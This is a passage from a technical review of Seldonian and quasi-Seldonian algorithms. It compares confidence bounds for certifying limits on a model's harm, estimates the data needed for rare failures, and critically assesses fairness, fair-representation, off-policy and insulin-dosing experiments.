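The safety test computes an upper confidence bound from a candidate's results on the held-back records, and whether the user gets a model can depend on the formula used for that bound. Suppose a hospital tolerates a miss rate of up to 5%, with δ = 0.05. The held-back records contain 1,000 malignant tumours, and the candidate misses 20 of them. Its measured miss rate is 2%, but the hospital can accept the candidate only if the bound is 5% or less.

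### One test result, several bounds

Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent cases and a known range. Let Z₁, …, Zₘ be the measurements, here 1 for each missed tumour and 0 for each recognised one. If Z̄ is their average and b is the distance between the smallest and largest possible values, the bound is

U = Z̄ + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With b = 1 and m = 1,000, the margin is 0.039, so the bound is 5.9% and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. At the same measured rate, the hospital would need data on 1,665 malignant tumours for the model to pass.

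The exact binomial bound works only for yes-or-no harms. If the true miss rate is p, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. After k misses, the bound is the value of p at which so few misses would occur with probability δ:

Σ (m choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0, …, k.

For 20 misses in 1,000 tumours, the solution is about 2.9%, so the algorithm returns the candidate. It would also have returned the candidate with four misses in 200 tumours.

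Student's t-test uses the measured spread of the data instead of the range:

U = Z̄ + t s/√m,

where s is the sample standard deviation (0.14 here) and t comes from a standard table (1.65 here). This gives 2.7%. The formula is exact if the measurements are normally distributed and approximately right if their average is close to normal.

For a bootstrap bound, a computer draws 1,000 records at random from the 1,000 test records, allowing repeats, and computes the miss rate. It does this thousands of times, and the bound is the value that 95% of the results do not exceed, about 2.8% here. The method assumes that the sample closely resembles the population.

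Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it has to hold for every distribution within the range, including one in which half of all cases are misses. That distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, more than three times the spread in the hospital's data. Sharper bounds exist that are just as valid. Alvarez (2024), in *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables*, compares several for harms measured on a scale from 0 to 1, including harms that come in degrees, which the exact binomial bound can't handle. One is a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality. It accepts a candidate with measured rate r under a limit L if

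exp( −m [ r ln(r/L) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − L)) ] ) ≤ δ.

For the hospital, the left side is about 0.000005, so the candidate passes easily. Another bound, by Bentkus, multiplies the binomial probability by e (about 2.72). Alvarez derives a third bound, which is strongest when the measured harm is far below the limit and weaker than the others when the harm is close to the limit.

The table shows how the methods behave on 1,000 malignant tumours. In the last column, a valid method stays at or below 5%.

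| Method | Bound after 20 misses | Most misses it accepts | Chance of accepting a model that misses just over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 5.9% | 11 | under one in a billion |
| Hoeffding, tighter form | 3.3% | 34 | about 1% |
| Bentkus | 3.1% | 35 | about 1% |
| Exact binomial | 2.9% | 38 | about 4% |
| Bootstrap | 2.8% | 39 or 40 | 6–8% |
| Student's t-test | 2.7% | 39 | about 6% |

Hoeffding's inequality gives the hospital far more protection than the 5% failure probability it asked for. As a result, a good candidate with a true miss rate of 2% would pass only about 2% of the time, whereas it would almost always pass with the exact bound.

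### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

An algorithm that uses the t-test or the bootstrap is only quasi-Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues defend such algorithms mainly by arguing that valid bounds can require an impractical amount of data.

The résumé example supports them. Aptitudes and predictions lie between −3 and 3, so a prediction error lies between −6 and 6, and the difference between two errors lies between −12 and 12. The range b is therefore 24. For 4,000 pairs of applicants, Hoeffding's margin is 0.52, while the t-test's is 0.043. With Hoeffding's bound, even a line with no measured gap would need about 106,000 pairs to pass a limit of 0.1. The published Seldonian algorithm, NDLR, appears to need fewer pairs, but only because it uses the largest possible prediction error (6) where the formula needs the range of the paired difference (24). The proof doesn't cover the resulting margin of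 0.13, though that margin is still three times as wide as the t-test's and so would be unlikely to give an employer a biased line.

Thomas and colleagues also note that scientists commonly use the t-test and the bootstrap, even in high-risk medical research. They admit that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and that a researcher could propose one whose assumptions are badly wrong. Designers should therefore state their assumptions and aim for a failure probability of at most roughly δ on most problems. They should not relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by saying it applies only to normally distributed data, because real data will be only approximately normal.

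One objection is that "roughly δ" doesn't specify how far the error rate can exceed δ. In the table the rate is 6% instead of 5%, which few hospitals would mind, but it can be much higher. Suppose a treatment model causes almost no harm to 999 patients in 1,000 and 100 points of harm to the remaining one. Its average harm is 0.1 points, twice a limit of 0.05. In 37% of tests on 1,000 patients, no patient will be badly harmed. The measurements will then all be close to zero, so the t-test's margin will be tiny and the model will pass.

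The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks, because researchers in a clinical trial usually choose the treatment for medical reasons, whereas a training algorithm searches for models predicted to pass the test. If the training records contain no severe cases, a model with rare, severe harms looks ideal in such a search because its measured harm and measured spread are both small. The search can therefore favour models for which the approximation fails, a weakness that valid bounds don't have.

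### Counting cases for rare harms

The hospital's earlier limit of 0.1% is much harder to certify than 5%. The best possible test result is no misses at all, and the exact binomial formula then reduces to (1 − p)ᵐ = δ. The number of cases needed is

m = ln δ / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p for δ = 0.05. The last column below applies when the limit is for a protected group that makes up 5% of the records, so that only one record in twenty counts.

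| Limit on the harm | Cases without a failure, exact bound | The same, Hoeffding | Records needed if the group is 5% of them (exact bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 | about 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million | about 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million | about 600,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion | about 60 million |

For missed cancers, the cases and records in this table are malignant tumours. If 1% of tumours are malignant, certifying a miss rate below 0.1% for the protected group would take about six million tumour records in the test set alone.

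These figures are minimums, because even a good model can miss some tumours. A model with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of missing none of 2,995 tumours. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need to test it on about 19,000 malignant tumours and allow up to 12 misses.

The t-test and the bootstrap can pass a model with less data, but their bounds are unreliable when misses are rare. If the test set contains no misses, the sample standard deviation is zero and no bootstrap sample contains a miss, so both methods give an upper bound of exactly zero, whether the hospital tested 20 tumours or 20,000. With 1,000 malignant tumours and a limit of 0.1%, a model that misses 0.11% would pass the t-test about 33% of the time.

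### What engineers learned about testing for rare failures

The same arithmetic applies to software testing. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure rate runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

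Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A tumour model is such a system. At that speed, it could process three million stored cases in three and a half days. But Butler and Finelli also note that somebody must determine whether each answer is correct. The hospital would therefore have to find three million malignant tumours with a reliable diagnosis.

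Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

There is then an even chance that the program will last as long again as it already has. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion of them. Strong prior belief can replace testing, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. To claim a median of a million hours after testing for a thousand, an observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts. Even a perfect track record adds limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten,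 and nothing else is known about it, the estimated probability that it will succeed next time is 11/12.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem on public roads. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A fleet of 10,000 cars could do it in about six weeks, but if the cars were unsafe, they would endanger other road users during the test. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

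None of this sets a fixed limit on what tests can prove. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective on the pair's earlier paper, rejects the numerical limits others had attributed to them and says the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifts the doubt to whether the simulation and the program that judges the answers are correct. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

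Most users of Seldonian algorithms would set limits far less demanding than one in a billion. A large organisation may well have enough data to certify, by testing, a 5% limit on missed cancers or a 0.1-point limit on a gap in mean errors. To certify by testing that a medical model kills at most one patient in ten million, a hospital would need about 30 million suitable records.

### Ways to reduce the cost

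Betting-based bounds let the user stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The hospital starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets against the claim that the miss rate is 5% or more. After each tumour it multiplies its money by

1 + λ(0.05 − Z),

where Z is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a recognised tumour multiplies the money by 1.025 and a miss multiplies it by 0.525. If the true miss rate is 5% or more, the money does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ = 20 units is at most δ. The hospital can therefore check after every tumour and accept the candidate once it has 20 units. A candidate that misses 2% would typically get there after about 270 tumours. An ordinary bound doesn't allow such repeated checks.

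When the limit is 0.1% and there are no failures, every valid bound needs at least 2,995 cases. A model with a failure rate slightly above the limit would complete 2,000 cases without a failure about 13% of the time, so any method that accepted it on that basis would violate a 5% guarantee. Betting as aggressively as possible also takes exactly 2,995 cases. To use fewer, the user needs information beyond a random sample of records.

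The protected group's small size raises the data requirement twentyfold only because the hospital draws records from all patients. If it can obtain a random sample of 2,995 malignant tumours from that group, perhaps with the help of other hospitals, it doesn't need the other 57,000 records.

Prior evidence can also support a safety guarantee. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, suggests asking how much test driving adds to the claims one could make beforehand. Its writer, who co-wrote a follow-up to the RAND study on self-driving cars, considers this question more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. The resulting guarantee is only as good as the prior belief, so this approach works for a car with independent brakes and years of engineering analysis but is harder to justify for a neural network whose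 weights nobody can interpret.

Extrapolation estimates the frequency of severe failures from milder or more common ones. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Extrapolation without further debugging takes less effort but relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution far beyond the data. For example, if harm occurs when some quantity is more than five standard deviations above its mean, it happens in about one case in 3.5 million under a normal distribution, but in roughly one in 9,000 under a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks much the same near the middle. A hundred test cases would seldom be enough to distinguish the two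 distributions, so an algorithm that relied on such an estimate would be quasi-Seldonian at best.

### When a t-test is good enough

There is little reason to use a t-test for a yes-or-no harm, since the exact binomial bound is valid, easy to compute and nearly as tight. The t-test is also least reliable when failures are few. Kalra and Paddock use a normal approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures, so the hospital's 20 misses would be too few.

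The t-test is defensible for averages of quantities that vary moderately, such as prediction errors, when there are many independent cases and no single case can change the result much. A user can check the last condition by adding one imaginary record with the worst possible value and recomputing the average. In the résumé example, the largest possible difference of 12 points moves the average of 4,000 pairs by 0.003, far below the limit of 0.1. In the treatment example, one patient with 100 points of harm moves the average of 1,000 patients by 0.1, twice that example's limit of 0.05. The t-test is safe in the treatment example only if someone can rule out such patients on other grounds.

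Heavy-tailed data fail this check less obviously, because the worst value may have no known limit. Examples include financial losses and the weights that algorithms use to evaluate a new decision policy from old records. Data may be heavy-tailed if a few cases account for much of the total, or if removing the largest value changes the bound a lot. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence, because extreme values may be possible but too rare to appear in the sample.

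If the t-test fails these checks, the user can switch to one of the sharper valid bounds, provided the harm has a known range. Capping each patient's harm at 10 points would supply a range, but the guarantee would then apply to the capped harm, and a patient who suffered 100 points would count as having suffered 10. The user should make this choice using the records reserved for choosing the candidate, or older data. A user who looks at the test records and then picks the method that accepts the candidate can no longer claim a failure probability of δ.

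## Checking by experiment that the guarantee holds

The proof that a Seldonian algorithm fails with probability at most δ doesn't cover programming mistakes. A programmer could accidentally let test records influence the choice of candidate, which would void the guarantee. For quasi-Seldonian algorithms, the proof is only approximate. The basic guarantee also doesn't cover how accurate the returned models will be or how much data the algorithm needs. Researchers investigate all of this by running the algorithm many times.

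### Three measurements

A single run is little evidence that the guarantee holds, because δ limits the share of possible data sets on which training returns an unsafe model. Researchers create many training sets of the same size, run the algorithm on each and check every returned model on a much larger set of other records. With synthetic data, they can compute the true harm directly. They repeat this with larger training sets. A worked example from UMass Amherst starts with 32 records and doubles the size up to 65,536, with 1,000 runs at each size.

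For each size, the researchers record three numbers:

- the average accuracy of the returned models
- the solution rate, which is the share of runs that return a model
- the failure rate, which is the share of runs that return a model that breaks the limit

A bad algorithm can do very well on any two of these measures. Least squares in the résumé example always returns a line and has the lowest squared error, but practically every line it returns breaks the limit of 0.1. An algorithm that always returns a classifier predicting a high grade average for every student satisfies all five fairness definitions, so only its low accuracy shows that it is bad. An algorithm that returns a model in one run out of a thousand can have a failure rate near zero and good accuracy in that one run.

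The horizontal axis of each plot shows the number of training records, and a dashed line on the failure plot marks δ. A method that ignores the harm often has a failure rate near 100% at every size. A penalty method's failure rate may start high and fall. In the earlier example of a penalty that removes the measured gap, it falls from about 60% with 100 applicants to 11% with 1,000. A Seldonian algorithm's failure curve should stay below the dashed line even at the smallest sizes. Its weakness is that its curve on the solution plot starts at zero and may still be at zero with the amount of data the user has. Its accuracy curve begins only where the algorithm returns models, and the first points may average just a few unusual runs.

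Thomas and colleagues ran this test on the résumé example with δ = 0.05 and 200 trials at each sample size. QNDLR, which uses the t-test, returned a line in more than half of the trials once it had around 10,000 applicants. NDLR, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, needed around 300,000. QNDLR's failure rate stayed below 5%, and NDLR never returned a line that broke the limit. The experiment seems to have used a wider range for Hoeffding's inequality than the published formula does, since NDLR needed so many applicants. Under the published range of 6 points, a line with no measured gap could pass with about 17,000 applicants, but the correct range of 24 points requires about 265,000.

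The measured failure rate is an estimate. If 250 runs produce no failures, the exact binomial bound puts the true failure rate at or below 1.2% with 95% confidence. After 20 runs without a failure, the bound is 13.9%. It takes 59 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, and 29 to show that it is below 10%.

A low failure rate also doesn't prove that the safety test works. With 10,000 applicants, only about 9% of QNDLR's candidates have a gap above 0.1, so the algorithm would fail in about 9% of runs even if a bug made every candidate pass. A more demanding check would be to run the safety test many times on a line whose gap is barely above the limit, using fresh data each time, and count how often the line passes.

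### Predicting students' grades

For a test on real data, Thomas and colleagues used the 43,303 Brazilian student records mentioned earlier. Each record contains a student's nine entrance exam scores and grade average over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. QNDLR had to keep the gap between the mean errors for women and men within 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05. The table shows the gap for each method.

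| Method | Gap in mean errors (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 |
| QNDLR | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

QNDLR nearly removed the standard methods' bias in favour of men, but its squared error was slightly higher. Thomas and colleagues warn against the common misreading that it predicted more accurately for everyone.

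The penalty with λ = 0.1 had almost no effect by itself, but QNDLR with the same penalty stayed within the limit. With λ = 1, the penalty alone was enough to stay within the limit in this experiment, but Thomas and colleagues argue from their error bars that using only the penalty would still break the limit with a probability above δ.

That argument is weak because of how they ran the experiment. They trained each method on all students but one, predicted the left-out student's grade average, and repeated this for every student. Any two of the 43,303 training sets therefore had all but one of their students in common. This is a good way to estimate the gap of a method trained on these records, but it doesn't show how the gap would vary if the university had admitted different students. The experiment also doesn't check the 95% probability that Thomas and colleagues state for QNDLR, which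 comes from the t-test.

The experiment also relied on the approximate guarantee. If grades and predictions both lie between 0 and 4, the difference between two prediction errors has a range of 16 points. With Hoeffding's inequality, even a model with no measured gap would need about 189,000 pairs of students to pass, roughly 11 times as many as QNDLR's test had.

### Five definitions of fairness on the same records

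The classification experiment measures failure rates. Thomas and colleagues trained their grade classifiers under each of the five fairness definitions, with δ = 0.05. They ran 250 trials at every training size. In each trial, they drew a training set at random and tested the resulting classifier on a larger sample of the remaining students.

The experiment compared a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian classifier with several ordinary linear classifiers and two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn trains classifiers to keep differences between groups, such as the gap in error rates, within a tolerance. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between a student's sex and the classifier's predictions, as a proxy for disparate impact. No classifier used sex to make its predictions.

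Both Seldonian classifiers had failure rates below 5% for every definition and training size. The ordinary classifiers typically broke the limits at all sizes. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints met the limits in some settings, but each broke them for at least one definition.

Part of this comparison is lopsided because Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact, and the version of Fairlearn that Thomas and colleagues used supported only demographic parity and equalised odds. For the other three definitions, they had Fairlearn enforce equalised odds instead, and one of the three tolerances they tried was 1.0, which imposes no limit because two rates can't differ by more than 1. The results for the definitions that each method was built for are more informative. Neither method has a separate safety test, and with small training sets, Fairness Constraints often broke the disparate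 impact limit and Fairlearn often broke the demographic parity limit.

The Seldonian algorithms needed more data than the alternatives, and their classifiers were sometimes less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. Thomas and colleagues show accuracy and data requirements only as curves, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough minimum for the amount of test data. Under demographic parity with a limit of 0.15, a classifier with no measured gap needs about 390 women and 390 men in the test data, and one with a measured gap of 0.10 needs about 3,500 of each.

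Of the experiments on real data described here, this one gives the best evidence that the guarantee holds, because 250 trials are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 10%. However, the trials aren't fully independent. Two random training sets of 20,000 students drawn from 43,303 share about 46% of their students, so the results vary less than they would across 250 separate groups.

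### The Seldonian Toolkit

Users can run the same kind of experiment with public software. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) presents two Python libraries and a graphical interface. In the interface, users select one of five common fairness constraints or build their own from blocks such as "positive rate for men". The Engine library takes the constraints, a data set and a type of model, and returns a trained model or "No Solution Found". The Experiments library repeats the training with different amounts of data and draws the three plots, with standard models or Fairlearn for comparison.

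The Engine works with models from common packages such as PyTorch, as long as they have a fixed set of adjustable numbers. UMass says this requirement excludes random forests, though the Experiments library can include them for comparison.

Hoag and colleagues demonstrate the plots on synthetic house prices, with a constraint that predictions be similarly accurate in two postal areas. Ordinary linear regression always broke the constraint. The Seldonian model never did, but it was less accurate, and the Engine returned nothing until it had about 1,000 records.

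According to Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, the toolkit supported only quasi-Seldonian algorithms when the tutorial was written, so its guarantees were approximate, although they have been described as provable.

Most users have only one data set and no larger one for measuring the true failure rate. The Seldonian Toolkit's documentation suggests bootstrap resampling, which treats the existing records as the whole population and draws training sets from them with replacement. This works well for simple models. But a resampled training set as large as the original contains about 63% of the original records, so a neural network that memorises its training data will be tested mostly on people whose records it was trained on. The measured failure rate could then be much too low.

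*Tutorial E* uses the toolkit to repeat the 2019 classification experiment with new code, a newer version of Fairlearn and 50 trials per data size. The quasi-Seldonian classifier again needed the most data to return a model and was the only one that always met the constraints. It needed slightly less data than in 2019, which Seldonian ML attributes to a different method of searching for candidates. Fairlearn never reached the best accuracy in 2019, but the newer version came close with almost any amount of data. It still broke constraints, and at most data sizes it had a high probability of breaking the one on disparate impact.

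The repeat shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the original code, but it is a weaker test of the guarantee. Even with no failures in 50 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, above the δ of 5%. The tutorial also used a demographic parity limit of 0.2 instead of 0.15, which is easier to meet.

### Fair representations

Some organisations convert people's records into a representation, a list of numbers that others use as input for their own models. These organisations can't know what those models will predict, so a fair representation has to limit the gap in positive predictions between groups for every model that anyone might build on it, including one designed to discriminate.

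A model that predicts a person's sex from the representation can reveal the worst-case gap. If it labels 54% of women and 46% of men as women, the gap between the two rates is 0.08. Under a limit of 0.08, no model may predict sex from the representation with more than 54% accuracy, averaged over the two groups.

In 2023, Luo and colleagues enforced the limit by bounding how much information the representation contains about the protected attribute. As described earlier, the strict version was so cautious on census records that its predictions suffered, so they also tested a relaxed version on those records and on photographs of faces, where the protected attribute was ethnicity. For a limit of 0.08 on the census records, the relaxed version allowed up to 0.32 units of information, over 70 times as much as the strict version had allowed for the looser limit of 0.2. It kept its failure rate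 at or below 10%, the chosen δ, and on the census records it gave the most accurate predictions of all the methods that met this target. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed version lacks the formal guarantee. They also had only ten training sets at each size, and even if a method succeeds on all ten, its true failure rate could still be 26%.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, an algorithm that uses an adversary, a model trained to predict the protected attribute from the representation. FRG's safety test runs the adversary on held-back records and uses a t-test to bound the resulting gap.

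They compared FRG with six other methods on three data sets, with δ = 0.1 and 20 trials per setting:

| Data set | Protected attribute | Example of a prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Sex | Income |
| Income (Californian records) | Marital status, in five classes | Income |
| Health (medical records) | Sex | An index of illness |

FRG returned a representation in at least 90% of trials and stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials. Four of the other methods (LMIFR, LAFTR, FCRL and CFAIR) met the limits on validation data but often broke them on test data. They did even worse when the researchers used their representations to guess the protected attribute, especially under strict limits.

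FARE, another of the six, also stayed within the limits with high probability. It certifies an upper bound on the gap, but users can't choose the limit in advance, and the certified bounds were often several times larger than the limit the researchers wanted.

FRG's predictions were at least as good as those of its rivals at similar gaps. Its advantage over the methods that reliably met the limits was greatest when the limits were strict. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.15 improved predictions only slightly, so a user gains little by accepting a higher risk of failure.

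The evidence for FRG's guarantee has three weaknesses. First, 20 trials are too few to confirm a failure rate below 10%, even if none fails. Second, the proof assumes the best possible adversary, while FRG trains an approximate one. If a stronger model could extract more information about sex, the true gap would be larger than the bound. The experiment also measures the worst case by training a model to guess sex, so it could miss the same information. Third, Luo and colleagues chose FRG's settings partly by how rarely they led to No Solution Found. A user who did this with the records reserved for the safety test would invalidate the stated δ.

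### Independent tests and use outside research

The algorithms' developers ran most of these tests. Thomas co-authored the 2019 experiments, both fair-representation papers and the toolkit paper. The 2025 paper has new co-authors at other universities, but none of these works reports a test by a group independent of the framework's developers. This doesn't make the results wrong, and anyone can check the student experiment because its data and code are public. But developers who test their own algorithms choose the problems, the limits and the settings of rival methods, and outsiders might choose harder cases.

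A more basic limitation is that all of the experiments draw training and test records at random from one data set, so both come from the same population. The main assumption behind the guarantee is then automatically true, and the experiments can't show what happens when it is false. In practice, a university would train its model on past students and apply it to future applicants. It also knows grade averages only for students who enrolled, whereas the model would make predictions for everyone who applies. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones would be more realistic, but it would still leave out the rejected applicants.

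Evidence of practical use is thin. On a web page from late 2019, Thomas listed ongoing trials with human participants on warning systems in partly automated cars, and a user study in which a Seldonian algorithm adjusted online tutorials. In 2023, Hoag and colleagues reported that six groups of graduate students at the University of Massachusetts were applying the toolkit to different problems. None of these sources mentions a company, hospital or public body that makes decisions with a Seldonian model, or gives failure rates from routine use, though some organisation may use the toolkit without publicising it. Thomas and colleagues call their own applications a proof of principle and say they are not a recommendation to deploy the trained models as they are.

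## Certifying a new decision policy from records of an old one

The Brazilian student records contain every student's grade average, so researchers can check any model's predictions against what happened. Treatment records show only how each patient did on the dose she received, not how she would have done on a different one. A hospital that wants to replace its dosing policy therefore has to judge the new policy from records of the old one, unless it is willing to try the new policy on patients first.

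A bank faces the same problem if it wants to know how a new lending classifier would affect applicants' savings two years later. Weber and colleagues point out that running the new classifier on old applications produces new predictions, but the savings on record are still the ones that followed the old classifier's decisions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling solves this by counting some records more than others. Suppose the old policy gives drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, at random, and the new policy would give each drug to half. Of 1,000 recorded patients, about 100 received B, but the new policy would have given it to about 500. The hospital therefore counts each B patient 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each A patient 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. If 80 of the 100 patients on B recovered and 540 of the 900 on A, the weighted recovery rate, which estimates the rate under the new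 policy, is (5 × 80 + 0.56 × 540)/1,000, or about 70%.

When a record contains several decisions, the weights multiply. The estimate from one record is

R × ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where R is the result, sₜ is what the policy knew at step t, aₜ is the action it took, and each π is the probability that a policy takes that action. The average over all records is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average result. The hospital doesn't need to know how the disease develops, because those probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out.

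However, the weights can become enormous. The table shows what happens if each record contains ten decisions between A and B.

| Times the old policy chose B | Share of records | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.025 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 165 |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 9,765,625 |

The weights average 1 over all possible records, but 93% of records have a weight below 0.25. The new policy would typically choose B about five times, and only about one old record in 670 looks like that. An estimate from 1,000 records therefore depends almost entirely on a few of them.

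This makes ordinary confidence bounds nearly useless. Suppose every patient recovers whatever the treatment, so the true recovery rate is 1 under any policy. A normal approximation needs about 480 records to bring the margin down to 0.1 when each record has one decision, and about 7.4 million when each has ten. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so its margin with 1,000 ten-decision records is about 378,000, even though the recovery rate can't exceed 1.

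### High-confidence policy improvement

In their 2015 work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues dealt with this by capping the weighted results. They scaled results to lie between 0 and 1 and wanted a lower bound on the new policy's average. If Xᵢ is the weighted result of record i, they replace it with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c) and compute

mean(Y) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s √(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where n is the number of records and s is the standard deviation of the capped values. Capping numbers that are never negative can only lower their average, so a valid lower bound for the capped average is also valid for the true one. The margin now depends on c instead of on the largest possible weight. The algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the records to choose c.

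In the ten-decision example with 1,000 records, a cap of 10 would typically give a lower bound of about 0.11. This is far more useful than Hoeffding's bound but still well below the true value of 1, mainly because the cap alone reduces the average to 0.30. Capping can't replace the missing records of patients who received B often.

The algorithm therefore also looks for new policies that the old records can say something about. It uses a fifth of the records to choose a candidate and the rest for the safety test. When data are scarce, it considers only mixtures of the old policy and a new one:

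π_mixed = α π_new + (1 − α) π_old.

If the old policy chooses B 10% of the time and α is 0.1, the mixture can choose B at most 19% of the time. The largest possible weight over ten decisions falls from 9.8 million to about 613. A small α limits how much the policy can improve, so the algorithm picks α by cross-validation. It repeatedly fits a policy to part of the training records and checks it on the rest.

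Thomas and colleagues also offered one version based on Student's t-test and another on a bootstrap. They tested all three bounds in 100,000 trials on a skewed distribution that resembles weighted results. The capped bound never failed at δ = 0.05. The bootstrap failed in about 5% of trials at every sample size, and the t-test failed less often than the bootstrap with small samples.

The t-test's caution is reassuring only when the user wants a lower bound on performance. A typical sample lacks the rare records with huge weights, so its average is too low and the lower bound is conservative. If the weighted quantity is a harm, the average understates the harm for the same reason, and the t-test may certify a dangerous policy.

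The experiments included Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a simulated car must climb out of a valley, and a marketing task, based on data from a Fortune 20 company, in which the policy chooses advertisements for web page visitors. In Mountain Car, the capped bound allowed an improvement after 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with the mixtures. The bootstrap sometimes needed only 50. The algorithm wrongly certified a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car and never in the marketing task, although that task had only ten trials.

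A company could run the algorithm repeatedly, collecting new records with each improved policy, but each round would have its own failure probability. The 2015 paper puts the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than min{1, 2δ}, which appears to be a misprint for the min{1, kδ} in the 2019 supplement by Thomas and colleagues. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing about the whole series. The repeated version that the researchers tested also reuses test records from earlier rounds, even though those records have already influenced the choice of later candidates. The researchers expect the resulting error to be small, but the proof covers this version only until the first change of policy.

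### The insulin study

The best-known test of a Seldonian algorithm for decision policies is the diabetes experiment in the *Science* paper. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a common formula for the dose is

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

CF and CR have to be tuned for each patient. For a meal with 80 grams of carbohydrate, the second term is 8 units of insulin if CR is 10 and 9.4 units if CR is 8.5. Too much insulin can cause low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death.

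Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials, and began with one of its ten simulated adults. They assumed a doctor had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. On each simulated day, the starting policy drew a random pair of values from these ranges, and the patient ate three meals of random size at random times. For this patient, the best CR was about 10, and values near 8.5 caused frequent low blood sugar.

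The algorithm could replace the doctor's ranges with one of 27 smaller ones, each covering a quarter of the original area. Importance sampling is simple here because a single draw of CR and CF governs the whole day, so there is only one weight per day and no weights to multiply. That weight is four if the day's values fall inside the smaller range and zero otherwise. After the algorithm's rescaling, the basic estimate for a smaller range is the average over the days whose values fell inside it. The researchers reduced the noise further with predictions from a second, deliberately inaccurate simulation of the patient. The settings that looked best in this simulation would have caused frequent low blood sugar, but its predictions still helped to separate the effect of the settings from that of the meals. Without them, the results were similar but somewhat weaker.

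The objective penalised the squared distance from a blood sugar of 108 mg/dL in every minute of the day, with twice the weight for low values. The constraint counted only the penalty for low values:

g(θ) = (low-blood-sugar penalty under θ) − (the same penalty under the starting policy).

δ was 0.05. Because there were only 27 candidates, the algorithm didn't hold back any data. It tested every candidate on all the records with a t-test and divided δ by 28, one part for each candidate and one for the starting policy. From the candidates that passed, it returned the one with the best estimated score. The standard method used the same estimates and the same objective, and simply returned the candidate with the best estimated score.

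The researchers ran 200 trials with between five days and a year of data. The certified algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data and always did after about five months. None of its policies made low blood sugar more common. With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could still be up to 1.5% under the exact bound, which is well below 5%.

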